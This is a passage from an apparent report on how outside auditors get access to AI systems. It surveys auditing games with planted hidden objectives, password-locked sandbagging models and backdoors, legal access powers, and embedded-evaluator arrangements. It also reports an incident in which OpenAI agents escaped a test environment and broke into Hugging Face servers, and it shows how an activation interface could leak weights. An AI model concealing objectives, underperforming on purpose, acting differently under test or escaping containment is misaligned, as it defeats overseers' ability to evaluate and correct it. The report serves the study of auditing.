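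A separate analysis by Zhong and colleagues suggests why. For each tool, they calculated how much of the variation in its scores depended on whether a field was in the hidden rule. The share was 56% for RelP, 19% for plain gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. It showed that the model had read the word "colour" whether or not colour affected the decision.

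The last row of the table comes from a program that uses no internals. It lists decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. Knowing the general form of the rule therefore helped nearly as much as having gradients. But an auditor of a real model wouldn't have that knowledge. RelP was also clearly better than the program at identifying the right fields, with an F1 score of 78.4% against 68.0% for models without explanations.

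#### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how much an internal tool can improve the best possible predictions. Let D be the decisions seen so far, V the target's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the target's decision on it. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, the unit for information in natural logarithms. If D already includes the target's decision on X, the information is zero and so is the gain.

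With enough queries, internals can't improve predictions about the inputs the auditor has tried, but they can reduce the number of queries needed or suggest which inputs to try next. The measured gains are consistent with this. When explanations were missing or false, RelP's advantage over having the decisions alone shrank as the number of known decisions grew. It was about 10 points with three decisions and smaller with ten.

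The gradients in *Pando* also measure how much each input field matters, which an auditor can test from outside. Changing one field at a time in a single input takes eleven queries and shows which changes alter the decision. Testing all ten inputs this way takes 110 queries. Zhong and colleagues didn't let the auditor choose its queries, but they name doing so as a next step. Their comparison shows how much gradients help an auditor who can't run such tests, but an API user usually can run them.

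### Games with human auditors

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in a reward system and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams of people to work out what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four succeeded. The result shows that people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about the value of access, because if one of four teams fails for reasons unrelated to its tools, there is a 25% chance that it is the team with the least access.

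*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same model to an automated auditor that had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The auditor succeeded in only 13% of attempts because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42% with no additional access.

#### Models that underperform on purpose

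In a game led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can detect models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a kind of password. Cedar did so on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model, and Oak only on computer security challenges. The other three were honest, but two had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. The third honest model, Yew, was a copy of the auditors' small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing.

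In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations, but the rules barred training the models or using gradients. They classified only Oak correctly. They judged all three honest models more than 90% likely to be underperforming, and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have exaggerated.)

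The auditors' probes had given them correct evidence about Cedar. Cedar scored higher for deception than the reference model across many tasks, although its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the auditors could not tell whether the probes measured deception or something else, so they mostly set this evidence aside. The tool-to-agent gap evidently affects human auditors as well as language models.

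In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution and checked whether its scores jumped. Cedar's did, and they raised their estimate that it was underperforming from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one honest model, which brought them to two right out of five. They wrongly lowered their suspicion of Oak, which they had run out of time to train on the security challenges. In a later test, one demonstration raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

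Some honest models also improved after training, one by 10 points on a science exam, so improvement doesn't prove that a model had been underperforming. Models with a planted password may also respond to training more easily than models whose underperformance was not planted. The final game had one team and five models, too few to estimate a detection rate.

The most useful access in this game was the ability to train the model. A suitable API could offer this, because the provider can run the training without showing the auditor any gradients or activations.

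### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

There is a fairly strong case that access to internals currently adds little to good prompting. In AuditBench and in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, the best black-box tools beat the best internal ones, even though the behaviours were planted. Planted behaviours should favour internal tools, because narrow training tends to leave readable traces in activations.

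Newer evidence from behaviours that nobody planted supports the same conclusion. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. Auditors with tools that read activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than auditors who had only read the transcript. An API user could also make the edits and observe their effects.

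Results from models with planted behaviours still vary a good deal with the behaviour and the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and gave an auditor internal tools as well as black-box ones. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how well interpretability tools work on such a model depends strongly on how researchers trained it.

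However, planted behaviours tend to be ones that prompting can find, because researchers usually confirm that the training worked by prompting the model and checking that the behaviour appears. No prompt without the secret key would reveal a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Cedar came close to this, since the auditors could not guess its password and its ordinary answers looked like those of an honest, weaker model. In that case, activations and training gave evidence that transcripts did not.

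The experiments also score auditors on identifying a model's behaviour, not the parts of the model that cause it. AuditBench counts an audit as successful once the auditor names the behaviour. The results so far therefore don't measure how much access to internals helps auditors find the attention heads or expert networks that produce the behaviour.

All these planted behaviours are also in single models. In a system like the one Ghosh and colleagues studied, an experimenter could plant a behaviour in one of ten members, or in the orchestrator, and compare auditors who see only final answers with auditors who have logs or weights. Questioning each member separately might help more than access to activations, because the system's final answers may never include anything the faulty member wrote.

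## What access do auditors of deployed systems get?

Auditors of commercial systems get only the access that a law or the developer gives them, whereas researchers decided what each auditor could use in the experiments with planted behaviours. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have tested versions of a model through an API.

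### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that API access is not enough for auditors. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and other rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When an audit finds a fault, auditors can learn little about its cause from black-box evidence, so the developer can do little more than train the model on the failed examples.

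With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also alter activations directly, or train the model on a few examples to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. Prompting can only produce examples of this. They argue that if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt. But a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, so the classifier would succeed even if the model never used the information.

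Outside-the-box information, such as documentation, training data and internal test results, helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if auditors know that a developer trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, they can test for particular social biases. If they know what the developer has already tested, they can concentrate on the gaps. In a multi-model system, the rules for choosing a fallback model would also be outside-the-box information.

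More access lets auditors run more kinds of tests, but it doesn't follow that they will find more. In AuditBench, tools that use a model's internals added little to good prompting. Casper and colleagues themselves say that gradient-based attacks are harder on text than on images, and that even full access doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests are less risky for the developer and don't depend on how the system works inside, which is convenient for a service whose developer keeps replacing its component models. The paper also says black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models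 secretly work against their developers, lists this problem among the limits of testing finished models.

### Access without a copy of the weights

Developers' main objection to white-box audits is that auditors could leak the model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that developers can offer de facto white-box access through an interface to their own servers, or bring the auditors into a secure room.

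An interface can still leak weights if it returns too much. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where W is a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and the interface returns both x and y for each token. An auditor who collects 4,096 tokens with linearly independent values of x can arrange the results as matrices X and Y and compute

W = YX⁻¹,

which recovers all 16.8 million weights if the numbers are precise enough. One long document might be sufficient. Returning only a probe's accuracy, or the effect of removing one attention head, would reveal far less. Casper and colleagues recommend a procedure for developers to object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate.

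The arrangements between an ordinary API and a full copy allow very different kinds of attribution.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Routing logs | Count calls and hand-overs, and find the requests that each member handled | Any measure of a member's effect on the answer |
| Interface that returns activations | Train probes, and score expert networks by the size of their outputs | Gradients, patching and ablation |
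| Interface that returns activations and gradients | Estimate the effect of patching each component | Exact measurements to check the estimates |
| Auditor's code running beside the weights | Patch, ablate and train, if the developer allows it | Freedom to inspect every intermediate number |
| Secure room at the developer's offices | The same, and follow up unexpected results at once | The right to take data away |

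The fourth arrangement is a proposal, described by Casper and colleagues, to give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their tests on these, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model. Auditors can use the mock model to check that their code works, but not to see what the real activations look like, so if they find something odd, they may need several more rounds of testing. This is a serious drawback for exploratory work, but only a minor one for a fixed test, such as removing each expert network in turn.

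Other industries already admit outsiders to sensitive sites. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also suggest confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. They think employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

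Companies may have reasons to refuse access even with security measures in place. An audit can reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and handle demands from courts. Audits also take staff time, which standard contracts and a dedicated contact person could reduce. These measures make access easier to grant, but a company that wants to hide problems would still have a reason to refuse.

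### What the law requires

The strongest legal power is in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a provider complies when the documents it has requested are insufficient. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can fine a provider that refuses access.

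The article doesn't mention activations, gradients or routing logs. An interface that returned them could count as an appropriate technical means, so the power could extend to de facto white-box access. However, the power applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so it is less clear whether the Commission could use it to examine an orchestrator, particularly one that is a small classifier or a fixed program.

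Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, a commitment Charnock and colleagues quote from the code's safety and security chapter. Under the code, evaluators should have appropriate access to the model, but it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year and to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, so it concerns the developer's conduct more than any particular model. The audit clause that Charnock and colleagues quote doesn't specify a level of access, and an auditor might satisfy it mainly with documents and interviews. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as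 Casper and colleagues mention.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside assessment.

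According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

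Auditors can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding the architecture limits attribution, because an auditor can't interpret the routing frequency of an expert network without knowing how many networks the model has or how its router works. Excluding customer data could also keep auditors from seeing real routing logs, unless Anthropic removed the requests and kept only the record of which model answered.

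Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three tiers of access, which covers narrow investigations and requires approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

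Giving an auditor extensive access doesn't ensure that the public sees much of the evidence. METR published its first results in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check METR's judgement where it matters most.

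#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), the company offered them access to resources such as model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needed.

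Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026) reports that they will get relevant code, datasets and training results, including the available reasoning and the model's rewards. They can also query checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

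Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Its staff will get access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, and to many transcripts and safety documents. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026) says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee will receive its unredacted report.

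Of the assessors, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has the task closest to attribution. It will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for the work is its own researchers, and says this looks like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but work designed to help the developer improve its models may not answer an independent auditor's questions.

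METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this arrangement is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Critics say these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. This reply is reasonable for a first attempt,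 but assessors still don't have employee-like access.

### What evaluators had before

METR's earlier work shows how much access can vary under the same general description. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR query their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the companies' internal use of AI agents instead of one model at a time. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged.

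In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. That required access to a working system, not only to a model. The later investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

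Some reviews rely mostly on outside-the-box access. To review Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other materials. In another review, METR notes that Anthropic's case on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's work with the institute and its US counterpart under voluntary agreements. Such agreements don't set a standard level of access. The institute's auditing game used specially prepared models, so it doesn't show what access the institute has to commercial systems.

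### One model or the whole service?

| Rule or assessment | Level of access | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | API, source code or other technical means | A general-purpose model |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" access | A model |
| Illinois SB 315 | None named in the audit clause | A developer's compliance |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Queries with raw reasoning, plus outside-the-box | Companies' internal AI agents |
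| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Employee-like, with exclusions | Risks across the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoint queries, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Checkpoint queries, code, data and reasoning | Selected models and claims |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Queries with raw reasoning, transcripts and documents | OpenAI's alignment tests |
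| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Training runs |

None of the assessments in the table examines how a public service chooses between models. METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest, but its exclusions make it hard to study this question. The other assessments concentrate on training, alignment and internal agents. That focus is sensible after the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves a customer-facing orchestrator and its fallback models largely unexamined.

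Evaluators have good reason to look beyond the model. OpenAI explains in its guidance on third-party evaluations that an agent's performance also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools, tracks information and recovers from mistakes. An orchestrator is part of such a setup, and even full access to each member's weights would not show which member the orchestrator calls or what happens when one is overloaded.

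### What to request for a three-model service

Suppose a health service answers a million questions a month with three models. A general model, A, handles 90% of them, and a stronger one, B, handles 9.5%. Model C, which specialises in medication, handles the remaining 0.5%, or 5,000 questions. If C is unavailable, B takes over. An auditor wants to know whether C is decisive, meaning that the answers to those 5,000 questions would be much worse without it.

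Suppose C gets 5% of its questions wrong and B would get 25% of them wrong. Removing C would cause 1,000 more wrong answers a month but raise the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If that rate is about 10%, an auditor who compared random questions with and without C would need about 720,000 answers from each version for the difference to equal two standard errors. An auditor who could pick out the questions C handles would need only 24 answers from each version, and 100 would put the difference at about four standard errors.

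The auditor would therefore need to ask for the following.

| Request | Purpose | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| Every model, version, instruction, filter and fallback rule, with dates of changes | To establish what C does and what replaces it | Outside-the-box |
| A log of which members handled each question, in what order, and the reason for any fallback | To find C's questions and separate deliberate choices from overload | Grey-box |
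| A sample of questions from each member, without personal details | To test the service on realistic cases | Outside-the-box |
| A frozen copy of the whole service, with controls to disable a member, force its selection or edit its messages | To measure C's effect on the final answer | Control of the system, without weights |
| Medical graders who don't know which version wrote each answer | To count errors and judge their severity | None |
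| The orchestrator's activations and gradients | To explain why it selects C, if the audit includes that question | De facto white-box |

The auditor would first replay logged questions on the unchanged copy. If the copy routes them differently from the live service, the later results may not apply to what customers receive. The auditor would then disable C and let the normal fallback rule choose a replacement.

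The auditor can test all seven combinations that leave at least one of the three models running, which takes 700 answers at 100 questions per combination. Disabling only C would not show whether B and C back each other up. The auditor should also force C to answer some questions that went to A or B, since the orchestrator may be sending medication questions to the wrong model.

The list doesn't include the weights of A, B or C, because the auditor can measure C's effect on the answers by disabling it. To protect patients' privacy, the developer could run the auditor's code on the logs, replay the selected questions on its own servers, and give the auditor only counts and de-identified answers. If the developer hands over the logs but refuses to provide a working copy, the auditor will know that C answered 5,000 questions but not whether B could have answered them just as well.
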